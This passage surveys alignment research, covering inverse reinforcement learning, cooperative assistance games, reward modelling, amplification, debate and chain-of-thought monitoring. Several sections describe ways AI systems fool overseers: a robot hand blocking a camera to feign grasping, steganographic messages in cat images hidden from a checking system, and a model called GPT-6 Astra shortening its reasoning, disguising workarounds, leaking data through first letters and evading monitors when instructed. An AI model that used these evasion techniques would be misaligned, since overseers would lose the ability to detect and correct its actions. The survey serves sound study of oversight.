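where V(a) is the action's value to the person and α is how reliably the person picks the better option. If the café is worth 2 and the bakery 1, someone with α = 1 chooses the café 73% of the time, and someone with α = 5 chooses it 99% of the time. With α = 0 the choice is random. Under this assumption every choice has some probability, so the algorithm can compare reward functions by how well they predict what the person did.

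### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that plain IRL does not give a robot the right objective. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not then try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the human's reward.

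It is harder to deal with IRL's assumption that the person performs the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee in the quickest way doesn't explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is, and a robot that only watches can't ask what a button does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a model in which people have a reason to teach and robots have a reason to ask. They defined a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL):

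M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ.
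- P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only the distribution. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. They get the same reward, which depends on θ, but the robot can base its choices only on the states and actions it has observed. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither activity needs a separate reward. Unlike the employee in the principal–agent problem of economics, the robot has no desires of its own, so any misalignment comes entirely from what it doesn't know.

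In the formal game, the robot maximizes the person's reward function, which need not represent happiness, though a popular account by the Future of Life Institute describes the robot's only purpose as making the person happy. Russell's group also applied the robot's uncertainty to shutdown in the off-switch game. Researchers now often call this family of models assistance games, as AXRP (2021) did when introducing an interview with Hadfield-Menell about his work.

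CIRL leaves out several difficulties that had worried Soares. He feared that a system would change its operator into someone easier to please, but in CIRL θ never changes, so the robot cannot gain by altering it. In his story of the friend in hiding, the operator can't tell whether the friend is really safe. This can't happen in CIRL because both players see the state of the world. The human also knows θ from the start, whereas real people often find out what they like by trying things. And P₀ has to give some probability to the correct θ, much as KWIK learning has to include the correct rule among its candidates. These assumptions made the problem precise enough for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to prove theorems about it.

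### Reducing two players to one

Planning for two agents who hold different information is extremely hard in general. General algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. CIRL is easier because the agents' information differs only in θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "make coffee if you prefer coffee, and tea if you prefer tea". This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent that acts without seeing the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states, or 200 if there are 10 world states and 20 possible values of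 θ. Any pair of policies in the original game has an equivalent policy in the POMDP that earns the same reward.

The robot therefore doesn't need to remember the whole history of the game. In at least one optimal pair of policies, the robot's action depends only on the current state and the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ.

If the human has 3 actions and θ has 20 possible values, the coordinator still has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules to choose from at each step. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016) said the reduction made the model applicable to small problems in practice. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor without losing the optimal solution, which let them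 solve games with more actions and more possible rewards.

Even with a faster solution, the coordinator must instruct both players, and nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at matching policies on their own. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) looks for an answer in how people already teach one another. The human chooses actions partly for what they will convey, and the robot considers why she would have chosen them, as a listener does with a speaker's words. The human also teaches in the solutions that Malik and colleagues computed, and the robot earns more reward for her by interpreting her actions this way.

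### When an expert demonstration is a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

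An expert who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ was above 0.5, two staples if it was below, and one of each if it was exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human values staples very slightly more.

| Human makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
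|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Making two staples, the expert's choice, gains her 0.02 on her own turn but loses her 4.10 on the robot's. She does better by making one staple and one paperclip, because the robot can then infer that she values the two about equally.

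Making two paperclips leads to a total value of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, while making one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. She should therefore make two paperclips only if 92θ exceeds 51, or θ is above about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these values she should make one of each. The robot has no reason to respond differently to this policy, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

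The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the gain in this one is small because the two policies differ only when θ is near the middle of its range. Over all values of θ, the expert policy earns an average of 69 and the teaching policy about 69.3. The result matters more for the design of learning systems, because a robot that assumes expert behaviour will misread users who have a reason to depart from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to start teaching in this way.

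"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also shows that once the lesson ends and the robot acts alone, it should act on the average value of θ under its beliefs. If it has learned only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, it acts as though θ were 1/6. A robot that thinks 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely therefore makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, just like a robot that is certain of 0.5. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions only while it can still learn from the answers. Ambiguity identification, by contrast, was meant to keep a system asking for as long as it might meet undecided cases.

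### The navigation experiment

To test teaching in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving on a grid. For the first half of the available time, a simulated human steered the robot while it observed. The robot then started from a random position and moved by itself. The reward at each square depended on the square's distance from certain points. The robot knew where these points were but had to learn how much the human valued or disliked each one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

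The simulated expert steered to maximize reward along the way. The simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists how much the path exposes the robot to each point, so φ(τ)·θ is the reward earned on the path. φ_θ is the exposure the robot would expect from someone whose reward parameter is θ, and η is the weight the teacher gives to matching it. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the most valuable area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that area is. The teacher visits both valuable areas, so the robot infers a reward map much closer to the true one.

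The experiment used 500 random reward functions in each of four conditions, with the human acting as expert or teacher and with either 3 or 10 points. The main measure was the robot's regret from acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Two other measures compared the inferred and true rewards more directly. The teacher did better on all three (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). Chance is a very unlikely explanation for these results, but the figures don't measure the size of the improvement. On the two secondary measures, the teacher's advantage also depended on the number of points, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took as evidence that 3 points are easier to teach than 10.

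The experiment also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest for an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfect behaviour also has trouble, because many reward functions predict the same perfect path, so the human cannot show the robot which one is right. No people took part in the experiment, so it shows that teaching would help this kind of learner, but not that people would teach it this way.

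### Imitating a trusted person

Taylor and colleagues doubted that anyone could be confident in a learned goal, because it might match people's real goals in every case so far but differ in one that nobody had yet discovered. In their "robust human imitation", the system's objective is to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think, which avoids having to state or infer what people value. They describe this as ambiguity identification taken to its logical conclusion, since consulting a person becomes the whole objective instead of a last resort.

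This objective is appealing because it limits how bad the result can be. Taylor and colleagues, following Christiano, argue that a system which optimizes it correctly does no worse than the trusted human would have done with the system's capabilities. A sensible person with those capabilities would presumably not fill the world with smiling animatronic figures, though the result might still be bad if people trusted the wrong person.

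The promise of imitating a trusted human depends on optimizing the objective correctly, and Taylor and colleagues saw several ways for this to fail. A system might perform brain surgery on the person to find out more exactly what they would have done. It is also difficult to design a score that always ranks better imitations higher. Taylor and colleagues proposed studying a system that trains on many of a particular person's answers to written questions, then has to answer new ones as that person would. A second system could check the imitations, but if it understood grammar and not content, the first would learn only to write grammatical nonsense.

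They were also unsure that imitation could scale to difficult work. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to build than a system trained to design the engine directly. This matters because they wanted safe systems to require only slightly more resources than unsafe ones.

Developers later trained large language models first to predict text, much of it written by people. This training resembles the proposed question-and-answer experiment, but it doesn't aim to imitate one trusted person and lacks the statistical guarantee that Taylor and colleagues were looking for.

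### Telling mistakes from preferences

A system that imitates a person also copies the person's mistakes. Engineers often want the system to learn a reward function instead, because that can let it outperform the person or work in a new environment. But then the system has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes. Taylor and colleagues thought inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might not scale safely for this reason, since people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

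Assuming that errors are random doesn't help when people make the same error repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as noise may predict this person's behaviour very well and still infer that they want to smoke.

Evans and colleagues therefore built two kinds of error into the model, false beliefs about the world and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value to the person by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at only $55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person values them at about $3.23 and $3.44 and plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day,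 they change their mind and take the $100.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café. Her route passes a doughnut shop, and she gives in once she is close to it. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café. Given the person's path, the model calculates a probability for each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and foresight.

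Given two choices of doughnuts and one of the café, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. A probability of 0.59 is only slightly above even odds, but that uncertainty seems appropriate for three observations. The model also allowed for other explanations. If a noodle shop on Beth's longer route was closed, for instance, she might have gone that way for noodles without knowing it was closed.

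Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same behaviour. In an experiment with 120 participants, the highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. The participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, which would have made these explanations more natural. The result is evidence that the model's inferences about familiar situations somewhat resemble people's, but it does not show whether people's inferences are correct.

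### The impossibility result and the replies to it

Evans and colleagues chose which errors to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a system could learn a person's errors and preferences together without such help. They call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner, p. A planner can contain any amount of rationality, habit or bias. Given a reward function R, it produces a policy π:

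p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Four explanations of why a person always chooses doughnuts over the café show the difficulty.

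| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Doughnuts | Always picks what they want most |
| Anything but doughnuts | Always picks what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Buys doughnuts regardless of what they want |
| The café, by a small margin | Plans well but gives in to temptation nearby |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't separate them, since each can be extended to fit whatever the person does there. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Their result is therefore a problem for MIRI's hope of extracting preferences from an increasingly accurate model of the operator, because accuracy alone isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a bound Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted rewards also applies here, so any policy's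 worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three explanations in the table need almost nothing more. For example, a program can produce the first one by taking the policy and giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to all others. An explanation like the last one also has to describe which of the person's actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Reversing both its planner and its reward gives an explanation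 of similar length in which the person wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe these simplicity results as semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They assume a "reasonable" language, but what counts as reasonable is a long-standing open question. The weaker claim, that behaviour rules out no reward function without assumptions about the planner, doesn't depend on the language.

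Their own reply is that designers need to supply "normative assumptions", which are claims about the reward or the planner that observations can't establish. People judge one another to be irrational all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions, which a system could perhaps be given. The participants who recognised temptation in Alice's walk seem to be an example. This is a reasonable answer to the theorem, but it means people still have to specify part of the goal. An error in that part could lead the system to a wrong reward function however much behaviour it observed.

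Another reply is that many apparent errors are good choices for a mind with limited time and computing power. A person who forgets an appointment may be saving mental effort for something else. If that were generally true, a system could treat people as rational within those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the reply assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

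Russell's reply, as the blogger TurnTrout summarizes it, is to use scientific knowledge of people to account for their irrationality. Psychologists know a lot about forgetting and temptation, but they also rely on assumptions when they call a choice a bias.

CIRL could help by letting people explain themselves. The original theory assumes that the human plays optimally, though Malik and colleagues later relaxed this assumption. But explanations are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. A robot that hears "I want to quit smoking" has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Most designers would accept that assumption, and it would settle the smoker's case, but it would be less useful for someone who is mistaken about what they want.

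### Assistance games for AI assistants

Developers of language models have mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as a promising alternative. Its co-authors include Russell and Dragan, who had worked on the original game. The paper criticises RLHF partly because it can reward deceptive behaviour. An assistant that scores well whenever its answer looks good to a person has an incentive to make bad answers look good. In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the user's actual reward, so making a useless answer convincing does not increase that payoff.

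Nine years after the first paper on assistance games, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that researchers had explored them only in simple settings. They attribute this to the need to solve intractable decision problems while uncertain about the user's goal, and to the need for an accurate model of how users behave. Their paper proposes a scalable way to solve such games. Shallow Review's overview of the research area, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, also lists work on training language-model agents to empower people.

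More computing power could help with planning, but designers would still have to decide how to model the user. Suppose a programmer keeps rewriting the same function by hand. An assistant could conclude that she enjoys the work and leave her to it, or that she doesn't know about a tool that would do it for her. Both explanations fit her behaviour. In an assistance game, the assistant has a reason to find out which is right only if its designers have included both in the user model.

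## Oversight when human judgment is scarce or can be fooled

Engineers can also train a system directly on people's judgments of what it does. This works only if people can judge often enough and accurately enough, and the 2016 agendas treated these conditions as separate problems. Scalable oversight, from Concrete Problems, means training a system well when the true evaluation is impractical to make often. Informed oversight, from MIRI's machine-learning agenda, means getting a system to act in ways an overseer can judge accurately. Taylor and colleagues note that this can be difficult even when feedback is easy to get, because the system is complex and may deceive its overseer.

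Giving the overseer unlimited time would solve the problem of scarce judgment but not necessarily the problem of deception. Amodei and colleagues' example of a true objective is how happy a user would be with a robot's cleaning after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. If the designer could spend those hours on every training example, scalable oversight would no longer be a problem. But the robot might have hidden a mess where the inspector would not find it in that time. Even a perfect method for scalable oversight therefore produces a system that satisfies an inspector who may be wrong.

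### Learning from a few evaluations

Designers who can't run the full evaluation every time have to train on something easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. Amodei and colleagues expect this to make side effects and reward hacking worse, because a thorough inspection might penalize damage or cheating that the simpler signal misses. They propose combining a few full evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect proxy.

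"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" approaches scarce oversight mainly through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of its attempts at a task but is judged on all of them. Suppose a robot cleans 1,000 offices and an inspector examines 100 of them. The aim is to use the other 900 in training as well, so that the robot learns almost as fast as it would from 1,000 inspections. The designer could train on the 100 alone, but the robot would learn slowly. The inspector may pick the 100 offices at random, or the robot may request the inspections that would teach it most.

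The agent can learn from the uninspected offices in several ways. It can train a model to predict the reward and use the predictions where it has no evaluation, giving less weight to uncertain ones. It can learn to recognise important events and ask about those. It can also observe what usually follows from each action, which helps it plan.

An important part of the task is to find proxies and learn when they are valid. The robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort. Amodei and colleagues argue that such an agent would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because this breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. More generally, it would have a reason to be open about its work, since it benefits from reliable feedback that is easy to get. This argument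 depends on the inspector looking under the rug. If the inspector doesn't look there in any of the 100 inspections, hiding a mess earns the same reward as removing it.

Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with very simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They proposed testing whether an agent that gets its reward in a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as quickly as one that gets it every time. They thought success quite likely because the rewards in such tasks are simple. Atari video games would come next, where an agent could learn from a few direct rewards that the number on the screen shows its score. Researchers could then make the game harder to oversee, for instance by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. After that, people could supply the rewards themselves, perhaps for a walking robot.

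Hierarchical reinforcement learning can make scarce evaluations more useful. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as "clean the kitchen", and gives each job to a sub-agent, which may divide it among others. If the top-level agent makes 10 decisions a day and each requires 1,000 movements, a single evaluation in the evening has to guide only 10 decisions instead of 10,000 movements. The sub-agents don't have to wait until evening, because the agents above them reward them for each completed job. But a sub-agent may earn this reward without serving the top-level agent's goal, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the person's. Amodei and colleagues thought this parallel might be fruitful.

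"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions distant supervision, in which people describe a system's decisions in general instead of judging them one by one. For example, they could tell a language system that the average sentence contains at least one noun. Researchers had used such hints to classify data, but extending them to agents was an open problem.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano had proposed "approval-directed agents", which take the action that a person would rate most highly after having time to consider it. The person doesn't have to write down a goal or be able to do the task, whereas human imitation requires someone who can do it. Taylor and colleagues thought this objective might be relatively easy to formalize and to optimize without many bad side effects. If a robot came up with a plan to clean the office by flooding it, the person would rate the plan badly and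 the robot would do something else. TAMER, an early framework of this kind that Knox and Stone published in 2009, trains a learner to pursue a person's short-term approval.

An approval-directed agent's decisions can't be much better than its overseer's judgment. A chess program of this kind makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, so a weak player would get a weak program. For difficult tasks, the proposal also assumes that a smarter agent can adequately oversee a simpler one, given time to deliberate. Taylor and colleagues give two examples in which this assumption fails.

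In one example, people train a system to write original novels. Even a system much less intelligent than its readers could copy an existing novel and reword it by a simple scheme so that a text search finds no match. A reader who compared the two books would notice the copying, but would first have to know which book to compare. Readers can therefore be fooled by a less intelligent system, because copying a novel is easier than detecting the copy.

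A reader with enough time could compare the novel with every book the system had trained on, so detecting plagiarism is partly a problem of limited time. More time doesn't help in the other example, in which system A makes pictures of cats and system B has to ensure that A isn't using them to send messages to system C. A digital picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, and changing the number's last binary digit, for example from 200 to 201, makes no visible difference. In pictures made as intended, these digits would be random. But A can encrypt a message with C's public key, so that only C's private key can decrypt it, and store the result in the last digits, where it also looks random. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has room for about 20,000 words. Without the private key, B has no effective way to tell such pictures from innocent ones, even if B is more intelligent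 than A.

Oversight can work despite many mistakes if the agent can't predict them. *Informed oversight*, by the LessWrong contributor jessicat (2016), describes an overseer who has a utility function U and gives the agent a reward R(y) for an action y. The agent has the right incentive if R(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose a plagiarized novel is worth 2 to the overseer. If she always gives it 8 because she can't see the copying, the agent can count on the extra 6 points. If her ratings only vary at random around 2, the agent gains nothing from her errors on average.

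### An action and a report

Christiano suggested that a system should output a report along with its action, to help the overseer evaluate the action. If the action is a story, the report could list the works the story refers to or copies from. The report should be as informative as possible, even when that lowers the story's rating.

One way to train such a system is to reward it for the sum of the overseer's rating and a measure of how informative its report is. But Saunders argues in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. This can favour concealment, as some made-up scores show.

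| What the system does | Rating of the novel | Informativeness of the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a novel and names the source | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Copies a novel and leaves out the source | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Writes a mediocre original and reports on it fully | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If the designer counts informativeness double, the honest original wins by 12 points to 11. But to give the concealing report its low score, the overseer has to know that it leaves something out, and if she could reliably tell that, she would hardly need the report.

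Taylor and colleagues were also unsure what form a report should take. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture, and the system might misbehave in another way that nobody had thought of. They therefore reviewed methods that show which features of the input led to a decision, or that use models simple enough for a person to inspect. They considered more transparent systems a good first step, but existing work had not dealt with systems capable of manipulating their overseers. They also said that researchers did not yet know what guarantee would justify trusting an overseer's assessment.

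### Learning from human preferences

The first large test came from OpenAI and DeepMind in June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that learned what to do only from people's choices between short video clips. They describe the set-up as a special case of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

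Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to earn more reward from a reward model. People watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. The reward model learned from their answers.

The reward model gives every step in a clip a predicted reward, and adding these up gives the clip's predicted return. If the two returns are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

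P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

For returns of 2 and 1, this is about 0.73. Returns of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference matters. The same formula describes a noisily rational choice between a café and a bakery, and it resembles the Elo system, which predicts the result of a chess game from the difference between the players' ratings.

Training penalizes the reward model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses the clip with a predicted return of 2, which the model gave a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31. If she chooses the other clip, the penalty is 1.31, and training changes the predicted rewards more. People occasionally press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This assumption lowers the 0.73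 to 0.71 and prevents any predicted probability from exceeding 0.95.

The experiments used several reward models, each trained on a different sample of the answers, and showed people the clips on which the models disagreed most. This resembles KWIK learning but lacks its guarantee. In some tasks, choosing clips by disagreement worsened performance.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true reward function that the researchers could hide from the agent and use to measure its performance. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers computed from the true reward to equally efficient, depending on the task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better, apparently because the researchers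 had told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agents improved substantially in most games, and in some they matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent learned more from this than from the game's own score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The results with human comparisons come from a single run per task, so small differences don't mean much.

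The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, to do backflips and land upright. In that time the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

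People had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same long volley indefinitely. The frozen reward functions that Concrete Problems had suggested as a remedy for reward hacking share this weakness.

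These results were encouraging for scalable oversight. The agents learned from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, far below the 10% of episodes in the test that Amodei and colleagues had proposed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing, so further savings in human time would no longer matter much. The experiment showed that a system can learn a complicated behaviour from few judgments, but people answered the average question in three to five seconds, so it didn't test what happens when a single good judgment takes hours, as in the office inspection example.

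One of the robots also showed the problem of informed oversight. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object because evaluators approved when it appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the trick further. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, but the researchers had to notice the trick first.

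Nothing in the experiment suggests that the robot had a model of the evaluators or intended to mislead them. Training that rewards whatever looks like success will reinforce some misleading behaviour even without such a model or intent.

### Reward modelling, amplification and debate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018) proposed reward modelling as a research direction in its own right, citing the experiments on human preferences and Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted rewards. OpenAI also applied the method to language models that summarize text. People compared summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and OpenAI trained the language model on the reward model's scores. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train their leading chat models.

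RLHF addresses the scarcity of human judgments, since a reward model can score far more answers than people could read. It doesn't help when people misjudge the answers the reward model learns from.

Amplification and debate are two proposals for improving the judgments themselves. In amplification, which Christiano developed, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current system. To check a novel for plagiarism, for example, the person could ask each copy to compare one chapter with part of a library. Developers then train a new system to give the answers this team would give, and the person uses copies of it to answer harder questions. Amplification resembles hierarchical reinforcement learning, but the person delegates parts of an evaluation rather than parts of a task.

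*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* objects that the proposal leaves too much open. Christiano could answer individual objections, but each answer seemed to make another difficulty worse, and the critic saw no single concrete arrangement in which the whole scheme would work. Success on one easy task would therefore not answer the objection.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which has won. If one system praises a plagiarized novel, the other can win by producing the original and pointing to a copied page. The judge then only has to compare two pages. Debate would help less with the cat pictures, because an opponent without the private key couldn't show that a picture contained a message. Debate can reduce the amount of human judgment needed and help expose deception, but only where the opponent can find the fault and the judge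 can recognise it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, returned to the case in which a system knows something its overseer can't see. They imagine training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searching for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions may tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The model "knows" about the tampering, since it needs that fact to predict the images. The problem is to get the model to report it. In the terms of the 2016 agendas, this is informed oversight of a system that could also build a delusion box.

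By 2026 researchers were considering AI agents that would do alignment research. Overseeing these agents would be harder because people would have to review arguments in a field where even experts lack a reliable test of what is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization would concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent's early work contains 50 errors that reviewers would find and 5 that they would miss. Training on the reviews might remove all 50 and leave the 5. The work would be much better, but the reviewers would see no errors and might trust it too much.

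The paper also predicts that agents will make mistakes unlike human ones, use arguments that people can't evaluate, and make the same errors as each other more often than human researchers do, because they may come from the same training. Shared errors would weaken amplification and debate when copies of one model check each other. The paper describes scalable oversight as one of the leading candidates for training agents on such work, but warns that it faces new difficulties there. Most of these difficulties would have counted as problems of informed oversight in 2016, since paying for more reviews would not remove them.

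### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can partly serve the purpose of Christiano's report, because it may reveal why the model chose an action. OpenAI has other AI models monitor the work of its most advanced systems, including their chains of thought, and alert people who can stop the work. These monitors reduce the human work that oversight requires, but they can only use the evidence they get.

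OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a paper a year earlier that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

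OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurements. Astra performs a task, and a monitor, usually GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps Astra took or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor detects by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% therefore scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

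OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor.

| What the monitor can see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The task and the chain of thought | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrows when the reasoning is longer |
| The task, the actions and the outputs | Easier to monitor |
| All of these | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. In coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a restriction. In some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. OpenAI doesn't take the wording in the coding tasks as proof of deliberate concealment, but such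 wording can mislead an overseer whether or not it is deliberate.

The better result for monitors that see only actions is also partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra scored better because it usually hid them in conspicuous comments in a web page, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler means, such as the first letters of words.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could then deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In one evaluation, Astra wrote much less when it was merely told that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, the closest equivalent to the messages in the cat pictures. But Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning,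 which makes hiding it less necessary.

These findings are relevant to informed oversight, although OpenAI describes chain-of-thought monitoring as part of scalable oversight. A monitor can be inexpensive enough to read every chain of thought and still miss what the model leaves out, and adding more monitoring of the same kind would not reveal it.

OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It released the model because other evaluations showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is evidence of improvement, but lower monitorability could account for part of the drop, because misbehaviour is flagged only if a monitor detects it. On 9 September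 OpenAI added a warning to consider the alignment results alongside the limits of its monitoring.

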